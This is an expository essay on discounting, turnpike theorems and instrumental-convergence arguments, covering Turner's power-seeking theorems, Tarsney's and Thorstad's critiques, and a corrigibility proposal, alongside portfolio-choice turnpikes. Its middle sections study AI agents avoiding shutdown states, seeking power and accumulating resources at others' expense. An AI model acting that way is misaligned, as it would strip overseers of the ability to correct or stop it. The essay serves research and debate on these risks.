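The agent therefore maximises its chance of success first, then chooses the shortest of the routes most likely to succeed. In one of their examples, a quick route may succeed at step 2, and a slower one always succeeds at step 3 or 4. If the quick route works 90% of the time and the slower one is equally likely to succeed at step 3 or step 4, the slower route is better only when γ is above about 0.932.

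Ayoub and colleagues then trained language models this way, discounting the reward for a correct answer according to the number of reasoning tokens. On GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, responses became substantially shorter while accuracy matched that of models trained without discounting. Ayoub and colleagues expect accuracy to fall if the pressure for brevity goes beyond a point that depends on the model and the problem. The intermediate steps matter to such an agent only through the delay they add and their effect on success, because the designers gave the steps no reward of their own, not because the agent is patient.

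### Loops, and worlds where nothing is final

The derivation assumed that the agent settles in a single state. In a finite world without chance, an agent that follows a fixed policy must eventually return to a state it has already visited, and it then repeats the same loop. Turner and colleagues describe every path as an approach followed by a cycle, and show that (1 − γ)V tends to the average reward around the cycle as γ approaches 1. A loop that gives rewards of 0, 0 and 2 in turn has an average of about 0.67, so a sufficiently patient agent prefers it to a state that gives 0.6 forever. Here "where it ends up" means the whole loop, including the two states that give no reward. In a world with chance, it means the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state.

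Version (b) also needs the first choice to be irreversible. Suppose a road leads from A's destination to B's, takes ten steps to travel and gives no reward. The agent can follow path A for ten steps, take the road, and then collect 0.6 per step forever. Compared with going straight to B, it gains 10 units at the beginning and loses at most 6 by arriving ten steps later, so this plan is better at every γ below 1.

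Adding the road changes a very patient agent's first move from B to A, although the agent still ends up in the same place. Without the road, the first move determines the destination, so a patient agent ignores the early rewards. Once the road is there, the agent can reach the best destination after either first move, so it chooses its first move based on the early rewards.

The same applies more generally when the agent can undo its moves. If it can go from one state to another and back in one step each way, it loses at most about one step's reward by being in the worse state. Turner and colleagues prove a version of this for power, their term for roughly the average reward per step an agent could obtain across a range of goals. The difference in power between two such states is at most (1 − γ) times the spread of possible rewards, so it shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

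It also matters that rewards are bounded. If the rewards at both destinations grew by 1% per step, both totals would be infinite for any γ above about 0.9901, and the agent could no longer choose a path by comparing them. In a world with infinitely many states, the approach might also lengthen without limit, because each extra step of preparation might lead to a slightly better destination. A more patient agent would then prepare for longer, and there may be no best policy as γ approaches 1.

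### A payoff on the last date

In the patience limit, the destination matters most because the agent collects its reward repeatedly. A single payoff on the last date matters less as the number of steps grows. Suppose one plan earns 0.6 per step for T steps, and another earns 0.5 per step plus a bonus of 20 at the end. Without discounting, the totals are 0.6T and 0.5T + 20, so the second plan is better if there are fewer than 200 steps. With 1,000 steps, the first plan earns 600 and the second earns 520, and the bonus adds only 0.02 per step to the average.

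Lengthening the horizon therefore makes the last moment matter less, if rewards accrue along the way and the final payoff stays the same size. Readers who take "terminal" to mean "final" might expect the opposite. An agent with a long horizon gets most of its value before the last moment, and that period includes nearly all the time it spends at its destination.

The conclusion changes if there are no rewards along the way. In the number game, the final number determines the whole score, whether the game lasts ten turns or ten thousand. The conclusion also changes if the final payoff grows in proportion to the length of the problem. A final bonus of 0.2 for every step completed would still add 0.2 to the average reward per step after a million steps.

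### The steady-state turnpike

Economists and control theorists have studied this long middle. In many problems, the best plan moves quickly to a particular state, stays near it most of the time, and leaves only when the end approaches. The economist Paul Samuelson and his co-authors compared that state to a turnpike, an American term for a toll motorway. A driver on a short trip may do best to stay on minor roads, but on a long enough trip it's worth a detour to join the motorway, wherever the trip starts and ends.

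Trélat and Zuazua's *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025) traces the idea from this early work on economic growth to its modern uses. Turner and colleagues cite Lionel McKenzie's 1976 work on the economic version as a precedent for their study of how optimal behaviour converges.

Samuelson's planner wants to end with a particular mix of capital. Until near the end, the best mix to hold is the one that grows fastest, even if the planner doesn't want to end with it. The planner may care only about the end state, but which end state it wants can have little influence on what it does most of the time.

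In the modern version, costs usually accrue along the way. Trélat and Zuazua prove a turnpike theorem for systems that change linearly with their state and controls, where each moment's cost depends on the squared distance of both from some target. The system must be controllable, meaning that the planner can steer it from any state to any other. Let T be the horizon, and let D₀ and D₁ be the distances of the required starting and final states from the steady state with the lowest running cost. At time t, the best plan's distance from that steady state is at most

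C(D₀ + D₁)(e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T − t))),

where C and ν are positive constants that don't depend on T or on the two end points. The first exponential fades as the start recedes, and the second becomes large only near the end.

For example, suppose a hall starts 10 degrees above its ideal temperature and must finish 10 degrees above it. The penalty per hour is the square of the distance from the ideal temperature, in degrees, plus the square of the rate of change, in degrees per hour. Here ν is 1, and the best plan brings the hall to within 0.1 degrees of the ideal after about 4.6 hours and keeps it there until about 4.6 hours before the end.

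| Horizon | Time within 0.1 degrees of the ideal | Share of the horizon | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 10.8 hours | 54% | 10 |
| 200 hours | 190.8 hours | 95% | 1 |
| 2,000 hours | 1,990.8 hours | 99.5% | 0.1 |

The total cost is about 200 in every row, half for cooling the hall at the start and half for warming it at the end. The final requirement fully determines what happens in the last few hours, but its cost per hour shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. Someone who observed the hall only in the middle would learn its ideal temperature but not the temperature it had to reach at the end.

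Trélat and Zuazua also describe a simpler plan that is nearly as good. The planner takes one unit of time to reach the steady state, holds the system there, and uses the last unit of time to reach the required final state.

The best place to spend the middle of a long horizon can be a moving path rather than a steady state. In one of Trélat and Zuazua's examples, the system has a single best steady state, with a running cost of 0.5 per unit of time. It can also travel round a large circle at no running cost, but getting onto the circle and back adds a large cost. Over 100 units of time, the total cost is about 52.4 for staying near the steady state and about 45.7 for using the circle. A longer horizon would widen the gap, because only the steady state keeps adding costs. The turnpike is therefore the circle, much as a patient agent may settle in a loop of states. Trélat and Zuazua also describe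 systems whose best long-run path is chaotic and never repeats.

When there are several steady states, the length of the horizon can determine which one the best plan stays near. In another example, the best plan stays around a nearby but worse steady state if the horizon is shorter than about 2.3 units of time, and moves to a better one if it is longer. A longer horizon has a similar effect here to a higher γ in the choice between paths A and B.

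When two steady states are equally good, the best choice between them can depend on where the system starts. In a version of the same system that must finish at 1 after 2 units of time, the two best steady states are at about 0.06 and 1.96. The best plan uses the lower one if the system starts below about 1.16, and the higher one if it starts above about 1.17. Both have the same running cost, so the choice depends on the cost of reaching and leaving each one.

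## Do patient agents with different terminal values behave alike along the way?

Samuelson's planner stays near the fastest-growing mix of capital for most of a long horizon, almost regardless of which mix it wants to end with. Version (c) extends this from end states to terminal values in general. It is the claim that patient agents that value quite different things will still act alike early on, because the same means are useful to all of them.

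The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of this thesis, called instrumental convergence, in 2012. Turner and colleagues quote his argument that certain instrumental values would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of "final goals" (terminal values) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The usual candidates include staying in existence, gathering resources and information, and keeping options open.

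Agents that act alike may still conflict. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy them both, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they are probably at odds.

Bostrom's statement leaves open how wide a "wide range" of goals is. Several later papers try to make it exact.

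### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. They start with a probability distribution over reward functions. For each reward function R, they take V\*(s), the best discounted total available from state s, and subtract R(s), the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. They then average the results and rescale them to an amount per step:

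Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in an absorbing state receives that state's reward forever, so the state's power is 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either, it picks the better one, and the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Turner and colleagues also describe a room where the agent can stay in one state but can visit the other only on alternate steps. For a very patient agent, the power there is 7/12.

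These figures depend on the distribution over goals. If the only goal we consider is a reward for being shut down, no state has more power than the shutdown state. To get a general result, Turner and colleagues need a way to compare goals that doesn't rely on one distribution.

### Counting goals by swapping their rewards

Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its rearrangements, which are all the ways of assigning its numbers to the states. They say that "most" reward functions favour option A over option B if, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements make A strictly better than B as make it strictly worse.

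Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man game that has three absorbing states. They assign the outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0, which can be arranged in six ways.

| Killed by ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

In the first row, the agent does best by dying. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry gives the second row, and swapping those of death and the apple gives the third. Both favour survival. The same swaps turn the fourth row, which also favours death, into the last two. Each utility function that favours death therefore has two variants of its own that favour survival, so four of the six functions favour survival.

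Two of the four surviving agents want the cherry and two want the apple, but all four avoid the ghost first and only then head for different fruit. Version (c) describes this pattern, although two of the six agents don't follow it.

The original theorems guarantee only that at least as many goals favour survival as favour death. Turner and Tadepalli prove a stronger result: if n different swaps each turn a goal that favours death into one that favours survival, and no two of the resulting goals coincide, then goals that favour survival outnumber those that favour death by at least n to one.

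They also show that the agent need not be optimal. It only needs to be retargetable, meaning that changing some setting of its decision procedure can redirect it from one outcome to another. One of their examples is an agent with a setting from 1 to 6 that chooses death if the setting is 1 and survival otherwise, so it survives under five of the six settings. An agent that heads for the ghost whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

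The count also depends on what the agent's values are about. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game, the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four all lead to death. If an agent cares only about which action it takes now, at least four times as many of its possible goals favour a fatal action as favour the ladder. If it cares about where it will be much later, most of its possible goals favour surviving by taking the ladder, because the ladder leads to the rest of the game.

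### Why average reward gives the strongest result

Turner and colleagues prove one theorem that covers every discount rate, but its conditions are hard to meet. The options available to the agent after one action must include a copy of those available after the other, and the copy must let the agent reach the matching states at the same times.

Timing matters in a modified Pac-Man example where the ghost is one step away and the cherry is ten. The agent gets no reward on the way, but once it arrives, it collects the utility of that outcome as a reward at every step. If death has utility 10 and the cherry 5, the agent goes to the ghost. If the utilities are swapped, it prefers the cherry only if 10γ⁹ is more than 5, which requires γ above about 0.926. At γ = 0.9, the agent goes to the ghost both before and after the swap, so the counting argument fails.

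In the patience limit, only the long-run patterns an agent can settle into matter, so Turner and colleagues compare sets of these destinations. If one set contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining destinations, then under most reward functions the agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller. Such agents therefore tend not to settle in any given state. Since an agent cannot leave a shutdown state, one that tends to settle elsewhere must avoid entering it. In the full Pac-Man game, the player can reach thousands of long-run patterns by staying alive.

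This theorem is about where agents settle, while version (c) is about what they do early on. For example, most average-reward maximisers will not stay forever in the exact centre of a room, but they may well walk through it. To draw a conclusion about the first move, we need a fork where each action commits the agent to a separate set of destinations. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

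Without a fork of this kind, seeking power can be a waste of time. In one of their examples, going north leads to a position with three possible destinations and a power of 3/4, while going north-east leads to a position with only two of those three and a power of 2/3. If we draw rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, going north-east is still optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the destination it rules out is the best of the three only a third of the time. The agent's reward function is fixed, so it gains nothing from options that serve only other goals.

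The argument from perfect patience (γ = 1) to ordinary patience is also incomplete. Power changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so at every γ close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding proof for how often an action is optimal to future work.

### Agents that care only about final outcomes

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney drops the assumption that agents add up rewards over time. Tarsney considers an agent that moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the outcome it reaches. The agent gives each outcome a utility from 0 to 1. To represent our ignorance of its goals, Tarsney draws these utilities from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utilities, and gives zero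 probability to an agent that is indifferent to everything.

He then distinguishes three grades of convergence. A way of ranking situations is *weakly* convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets Tarsney's conditions.

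Power here means the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. Whether power is a convergent goal depends on how we define a wider range.

| What the stronger position offers | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | Strict |
| Room to shift the odds in every direction from any lottery the weaker one offers | Absolute |
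| A relabelled copy of the weaker one's lotteries, and more | Weak only |
| Room to shift the odds in every direction from such a copy | Strict |

The result is strongest when the agent has room in every direction, because any agent that prefers some outcomes to others can use that room. It can take the lottery it would have chosen in the weaker position and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might come close to providing this room.

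An action may offer a relabelled copy of another action's options, plus extra ones, without leading more agents to choose it. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between the same lottery with the probabilities of outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and a lottery with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The extra lottery doesn't lead more agents to go down, because only agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1 would choose it, and they would go down for the swapped lottery anyway. An agent with random preferences is therefore equally likely to go either way.

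Survival fits the first row of the table, with some idealisation. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so it has only one lottery left. A surviving agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Free information fits a similar pattern because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

Agents may also give up resources or take risks to gain power. Suppose an agent values the weaker position at 0.6, the stronger one at 0.7, and a failed attempt to reach the stronger one at 0. The agent will make the attempt if the risk of failure is below one in seven.

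### Why options often can't be ranked by power

Tarsney concedes that real choices will rarely, if ever, meet the conditions in the first two rows. Most actions close off some possibilities while opening others, so comparing them requires weighing different kinds of power against each other. He proves that no complete ranking can do this for all agents.

The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With ten possible outcomes, an agent can either rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or give one a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12. An agent that is easy to please assigns a utility of 1 to nine outcomes and 0 to the other. An agent that is hard to please assigns a utility of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other nine.

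| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent is easy to please and wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the second is hard to please and wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Even if we don't know which outcome is special, we need to know the agent's type to predict its choice. Most agents will rule an outcome out if nearly all of them are easy to please, but most will make one more likely if nearly all are hard to please. Any ranking that places one option above the other is therefore wrong for one of these populations.

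This seriously limits version (c), because agents with different terminal values can make different first moves even when each seeks a form of power.

The problem largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be worth more to any agent. Near-absolute power is worth almost as much, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly.

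How much an agent should risk for power still depends on what it can expect without it. If its best outcome has a utility of 1 and a failed bid for power has a utility of 0, an agent that can expect 0.1 without seeking power should make the attempt when its chance of success is above 10%, while an agent that can expect 0.9 should do so only when the chance is above 90%. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence will be less informative about AI agents in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can get close to absolute power and those who try stand to lose a lot.

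An agent can gain power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. In Tarsney's example, some very deferential friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way.

### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's statement moves from what would help agents to what they are likely to pursue. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this step needs its own defence, and that the argument for catastrophic risk needs a further one. He distinguishes three claims:

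- *Goal Realization*: some things would improve the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Goal Realization can therefore be true of money even though Goal Pursuit is false of robbery.

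Tarsney's model partly closes this gap, because an agent's utility function covers everything it cares about, including the harm done by a robbery. But robbery then no longer counts as a simple gain in power. The robber gains some possible outcomes and loses others, such as being honest and solvent, so the positions with and without the robbery may not be comparable. The model gives a firm prediction when an agent gives up nothing, but an agent that cares about people at all would probably give something up by disempowering humanity.

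Thorstad also argues that the theorems about shutdown suggest an agent will resist being turned off, which matters if it is already trying to do something terrible, but don't support the claim that needs support, that it will try. An agent with power in Turner and colleagues' sense is well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to save the whales or to benefit humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

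His next objection is to predicting behaviour by counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and most reward functions favour going there. If agents would therefore go there, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see all the sheep as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

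The same problem arises in the three-outcome version of Pac-Man. If we count death by a red, a blue and a pink ghost as three separate outcomes, there are three ways to die and only two fruits. When all five outcomes have different utilities, a fatal outcome is best in three fifths of the possible orderings, even though we have only described the game's endings more finely. Tarsney's argument for survival is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares what an agent can bring about alive with what it can bring about dead, but it still relies on the assumption that a living agent can reproduce whatever would have happened without it.

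### What permuted goals say about trained agents

Even if we could settle on the right list of outcomes, counting possible goals would help us predict a particular agent's goals only if that agent could easily have had the others. Thorstad compares helping an elderly woman across the road, which he values at 1, with robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of someone who would rather rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most arrangements of the values rank a crime highest, but this doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one. He didn't get his values at random from his upbringing, and he argues that an AI system wouldn't get its values at random from training either.

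Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI agents will be random or anything like it, and he accepts that they may have values that make them averse to seeking power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The reward function used in training may also differ from the trained system's goals. Turner and Tadepalli note that they use "reward function" loosely for an agent's goals. In training, reward determines how the learning process adjusts the network, and the resulting network may not pursue reward in new situations. Permuting the reward function therefore shows how the best possible behaviour would change, but not necessarily how the trained system's goals would change.

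Turner (2024) has since criticised this style of argument in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, calling both power-seeking papers "irrelevant counting arguments" and regretting the thousands of hours spent on the theorems. The memo mainly targets a related argument, that training will probably produce AIs that secretly plot against people because there are more possible AIs of that kind than of any other.

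Turner's counterexample, taken from an essay by other researchers, is a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and only a tiny proportion of the functions that fit the examples get even half of the remaining sums right. If training picked at random from all the functions that fit the examples, the network would almost certainly fail to learn addition. Such networks do learn it, so training strongly favours some functions over others, and we can't find out which by counting them.

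This example shows that what is true of most possible goals need not be true of most trained agents, so counting goals isn't enough. It doesn't show that trained agents will have safe goals, since training could favour goals for which power is useful as easily as goals for which it isn't. Turner still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for an agent's own utility function over the plans it considers, but he no longer thinks studying optimal policies is a good guide to real systems. In the memo, he still worries that people will deliberately build AIs into autonomous agents and give them large-scale projects. Such systems would have distant goals because someone had assigned them.

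### Do instrumental goals limit themselves?

In the arguments so far, an agent wants as much as possible of each instrumental goal. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue that pursuing something as a means brings limits that pursuing it as an end does not.

"Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals" describes someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, this person doesn't care if the oven melts or the leftover eggs break. But if the baker first has to go out and buy cocoa powder, the eggs must survive the trip, because the cake needs them too. Buying cocoa is a subgoal, so the baker has to pursue it without undermining the other subgoals that serve the same end.

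The limits become broader when the cake is only a means. In the second example, a customer orders a cake from a chef who cares only about the restaurant's long-term success. The chef doesn't know what later customers will order, so wasting ingredients or damaging tools could interfere with almost any future dish. Other chefs are working in the same kitchen, so the chef also has reason to be predictable, for instance by putting the eggs back where the others will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for nearly every dish, so the chef leaves them available and may even clear a counter for someone else, whereas a chef whose terminal goal was this one cake might take them all.

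Wentworth and Lorell see this as a possible route to *corrigibility*, which means that an AI lets people correct it and doesn't work against their attempts. If much the same resources are useful for most goals in the world at large, an AI that avoided interfering with anyone's access to them would mostly stay out of everyone's way. They also ask whether an AI needs a terminal goal at all, or whether perhaps all its goals could be instrumental, with the limits built in.

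In the discussion under the essay, alignment researcher Max Harms objects that the chefs look after one another because they all work for the same restaurant. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that the chef might be perfectly happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. Harms expects that an AI with only convergent instrumental goals would be fairly easy to build and would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. He sees no reason it would respect agents with other terminal goals, or let people spend the money it had collected.

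The authors reply that Harms is thinking about separate agents, while their proposal is about the form of a subgoal. They picture each subgoal as an optimisation problem with constraints that rule out interfering with other subgoals. They hope that much the same constraints will appear whatever the terminal goal is, so that a designer could keep the constraints and discard the goal. An AI built this way might still make a great many batteries and robots, but only in ways that left other plans intact and made the batteries and robots easy for others to use.

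Harms found this clarification helpful but remained doubtful. A planner with a terminal goal can check each step against it, whereas a planner without one has to rely on the constraints alone. In his view, constraints usually either fail in an unforeseen case or stop the agent from doing anything useful. A corrigible agent as he conceives it avoids both problems by asking the person it answers to for help, but Wentworth and Lorell's proposal doesn't necessarily include such a person.

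Another commenter points out that even a shared terminal goal doesn't always protect the subgoals beneath it. A head chef may close the restaurant for renovation so that it does better afterwards, leaving the other chefs unable to cook or earn their pay there until it reopens. An agent has reason to limit how it pursues a subgoal only to the extent that its terminal goal depends on what the limit protects. The baker takes care of the eggs because the cake needs them, which is no reason to take care of a neighbour's eggs.

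Wentworth and Lorell's proposal therefore depends on finding constraints that still protect other people's plans when the AI has no stake in them. They call their picture informal and leave the exact definition of an instrumental goal to further research. One experiment they suggest is to train many copies of a system to work together on shared goals in a varied environment, and see whether they learn to stay out of one another's way. This experiment would test their account of the kitchen, but it would also have to include someone like the taxi driver to answer Harms.

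## Does the shape of the utility function still matter over a long horizon?

Two agents that want the same thing can still act differently if they differ in how much they value having more of it. If an agent cares only about its final stock of some resource, such as money or energy, version (a) is true by assumption. The agent still needs a utility function to weigh a guaranteed small stock against a chance of a large one.

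The shape of the utility function still matters over a long horizon, even though we might expect luck to even out over enough rounds. A long horizon can make the function's shape at low levels irrelevant to early choices, but its shape at high levels keeps mattering however long the horizon is.

### Risk aversion in a repeated bet

An agent is risk-averse if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Economists often describe the strength of this preference with a single number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, R. If R is constant, marginal utility (the extra utility from one more unit) falls in proportion to w^(−R), where w is the stock. Doubling the stock leaves marginal utility unchanged at R = 0, halves it at R = 1 and quarters it at R = 2. The utility functions with this property are

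u(w) = w^(1−R)/(1 − R), or log w if R = 1.

If a coin toss doubles the agent's stock on heads and takes away a share of it on tails, an agent with R = 0 would risk its whole stock. With R = 1 it would risk up to half, and with R = 2 up to a third. These shares don't depend on the size of the stock, which is why R is called "constant".

Now suppose the agent can make an even-money bet every round, with a 60% chance of winning. If it stakes a share f of its stock, the stock changes by a factor of 1 + f after a win and 1 − f after a loss. For R above 0, the best share satisfies

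0.6(1 + f)^(−R) = 0.4(1 − f)^(−R).

With R = 0, each unit staked returns 1.2 on average, so the agent stakes everything. The table shows the results for a starting stock of 1.

| R | Utility | Share staked each round | Average stock after ten rounds | Median stock after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | w | 100% | 6.19 | 0 |
| 1 | log w | 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| 2 | −1/w | 10.1% | 1.22 | 1.16 |

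The agent with linear utility (R = 0) ends with 6.2 times its starting stock on average, but it has only a 0.6% chance of ending with anything. To do so it must win all ten rounds, which leaves it with 1,024 units.

More rounds don't make this agent more cautious. In *When and why should you use the Kelly criterion?*, Baker says he tried to prove a friend wrong on this point using dynamic programming, but changed his own mind instead. In the last round, the agent stakes everything, so each unit it holds before that round is worth 1.2. The second-to-last round is then the same problem with every payoff multiplied by 1.2, so the agent stakes everything again, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The agents with R = 1 and R = 2 also stake the same share in every round, because their best share depends on neither the current stock nor the number of rounds left.

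### What a long horizon strips away

Most utility functions don't have a constant R. *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues, 2011) proves a theorem that covers many of the others. It considers two investors who start with the same wealth and care only about their final wealth. One has a constant R. The other has a different utility function, but the ratio of its marginal utility to w^(−R) tends to 1 as wealth w grows. As the horizon lengthens, the two investors' portfolios and wealth become almost identical over any fixed period at the start. The theorem assumes that the market contains a safe asset that grows without limit, that trading can't produce risk-free profits, and that expected utility is finite. It also restricts how returns vary over time.

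This is the investor's turnpike theorem. It describes the beginning of a plan, unlike the steady-state turnpike, which describes the long middle.

Suppose an agent starts with 100 units. Each round it can make the 60% bet, and then everything it holds grows by 5%. It must finish with more than 80 units, and its utility is −1/(w − 80). At a final stock of 160, its marginal utility is four times that of an agent with R = 2 and no minimum. At 8,000, it is only 2% higher. The agent's best plan is to set aside a reserve that will grow to 80 by the end and stake 10.1% of the rest each round.

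| Rounds to go | Reserve | First stake with the minimum | First stake, R = 2 | First stake, R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.1 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 20 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 20 |

With 100 rounds to go, the minimum hardly affects the first stake, because a reserve of 0.6 is enough to meet it. But the agent with R = 1 still stakes about twice as much as the other two. The long horizon has reduced each utility function to its *tail*, its behaviour at high wealth, and it does nothing to make different tails alike. (The economist Jan Mossin proved the first theorem of this kind in 1968, for a family of utility functions that includes this one.)

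Without the 5% safe growth, the reserve in the example would have to be 80 from the start, and the first stake would be 2.0 whatever the horizon. Bian and Zheng (2014) give the economic intuition in *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment Model*, drawing on earlier work by Cox and Huang. With a positive interest rate, securing any fixed payoff costs almost nothing if the payoff is far enough away. At 5% a round, an investor can guarantee 1,000 units in 200 rounds by setting aside 0.06 now. Nearly all the investor's money therefore goes towards payoffs with no upper limit, whose value depends on the tail of the utility function.

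How long the horizon must be depends on the market and the utility function. Yamamichi (2025), in *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice*, finds that the gap between the two investors typically shrinks exponentially. The rate depends on how fast the price of a guaranteed future unit falls as its date gets later, and on how quickly the utility function comes to resemble a power function. In the example, a unit guaranteed in T rounds costs 1/1.05ᵀ now, and the gap between the first stakes of the agent with the minimum and the agent with R = 2 shrinks in proportion to that price.

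Over a long enough horizon, an agent whose utility is a mixture of several functions ends up acting on just one of them. Guasoni and colleagues consider a retirement fund that pools the savings of people with different values of R. Its manager maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose the fund's marginal utility is 1/w + 1,000/w². The second term is larger while w is below 1,000, but at w = 1,000,000 it is only a thousandth of the first. Over a long enough horizon, the manager therefore invests as the least risk-averse member would want, whatever positive weights the members have. Guasoni and colleagues point out that the fund will then take more risk than most members would like.

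If safe growth isn't available, the agent's attitude to very low wealth can matter as well. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, study agents whose utility falls without limit as they approach ruin and rises without limit as they grow richer. (This Samuelson is Larry, not Paul.) Over a long horizon, such an agent considers only the options for which its hope of wealth outweighs its fear of ruin, and picks the one with the best prospects for extreme growth. If there are no such options, it picks the one that makes ruin least severe.

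### Tails that no power function matches

The theorem fails for some ordinary-looking utility functions. Bian and Zheng give the example u(w) = 1 − e^(−w). Its relative risk aversion equals w, which rises without limit as the agent gets richer, so no constant R describes the function's tail.

With this utility, an agent making the 60% bet in the last round of a game without growth would stake 0.2 units, whether it held 100 units or 100,000. If its stock grows by 5% after every bet, it stakes less in earlier rounds, because any gain or loss will have grown by the end. It stakes 0.12 units with 10 rounds to go, and 0.0015 with 100. A longer horizon makes its first bet smaller, whereas an agent with R = 2 always stakes 10.1% of its stock. Bian and Zheng find that in a market where prices move continuously, the amount in the risky asset also tends to zero as the horizon grows.

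A utility function can have an upper limit and still obey the theorem. For example, −1/w can never exceed 0, yet it obeys the theorem, as does every utility function with constant R above 1. The function 1 − e^(−w), which can never exceed 1, does not obey it because it approaches its limit too quickly. When the stock doubles from 10 to 20, the distance from the limit halves for −1/w, but falls by a factor of about 22,000 for 1 − e^(−w). The agent with R = 2 can therefore always gain a substantial share of the utility it is still missing. Bian and Zheng prove that the theorem applies to any bounded utility function whose distance from its limit shrinks like a power of wealth. The theorem fails if there is a hard cap beyond which extra wealth has no value.

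### When spending along the way counts

The investors so far cared only about final wealth. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (Bian and Zheng, 2018) adds utility from consumption throughout the period, discounted over time. The investor then has two utility functions, one for consumption and one for final wealth, and these can have different tails.

There is a threshold value of R, which depends on the interest rate, the discount rate and the market's reward for risk. In the paper's numerical example it is 0.5. If either utility function has an R below the threshold, the investment strategy converges to that of the less risk-averse function. If both have an R above it, the strategy generally converges to one that doesn't invest a constant share of wealth, so the turnpike fails. An exception is when the consumption utility is exactly a power function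 with R between 0 and 1.

Convergence can also be very slow. Suppose R is 1/3 for final wealth and 2/3 for consumption, and the interest rate is 2%. As the horizon grows, the agent's holding of the risky asset approaches 3 times its wealth, financed by borrowing. The holding is 2.61 times its wealth with one year to go, 1.67 with 25 years, 2.50 with 100 years and 2.98 with 200. An observer who compared only the horizons of 1 and 25 years would conclude that longer horizons make this agent more cautious.

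In another case, R is 2/3 for final wealth and 4/5 for consumption, both above the threshold. The agent's investments converge to those of an agent with R = 4/5, even though that is the more risk-averse of the two. This happens because the agent sets aside part of its current wealth for future consumption and the rest for final wealth, and over a long enough horizon one part makes up almost all of the total. In this case that part is the wealth set aside for consumption, so the agent invests as if final wealth did not matter.

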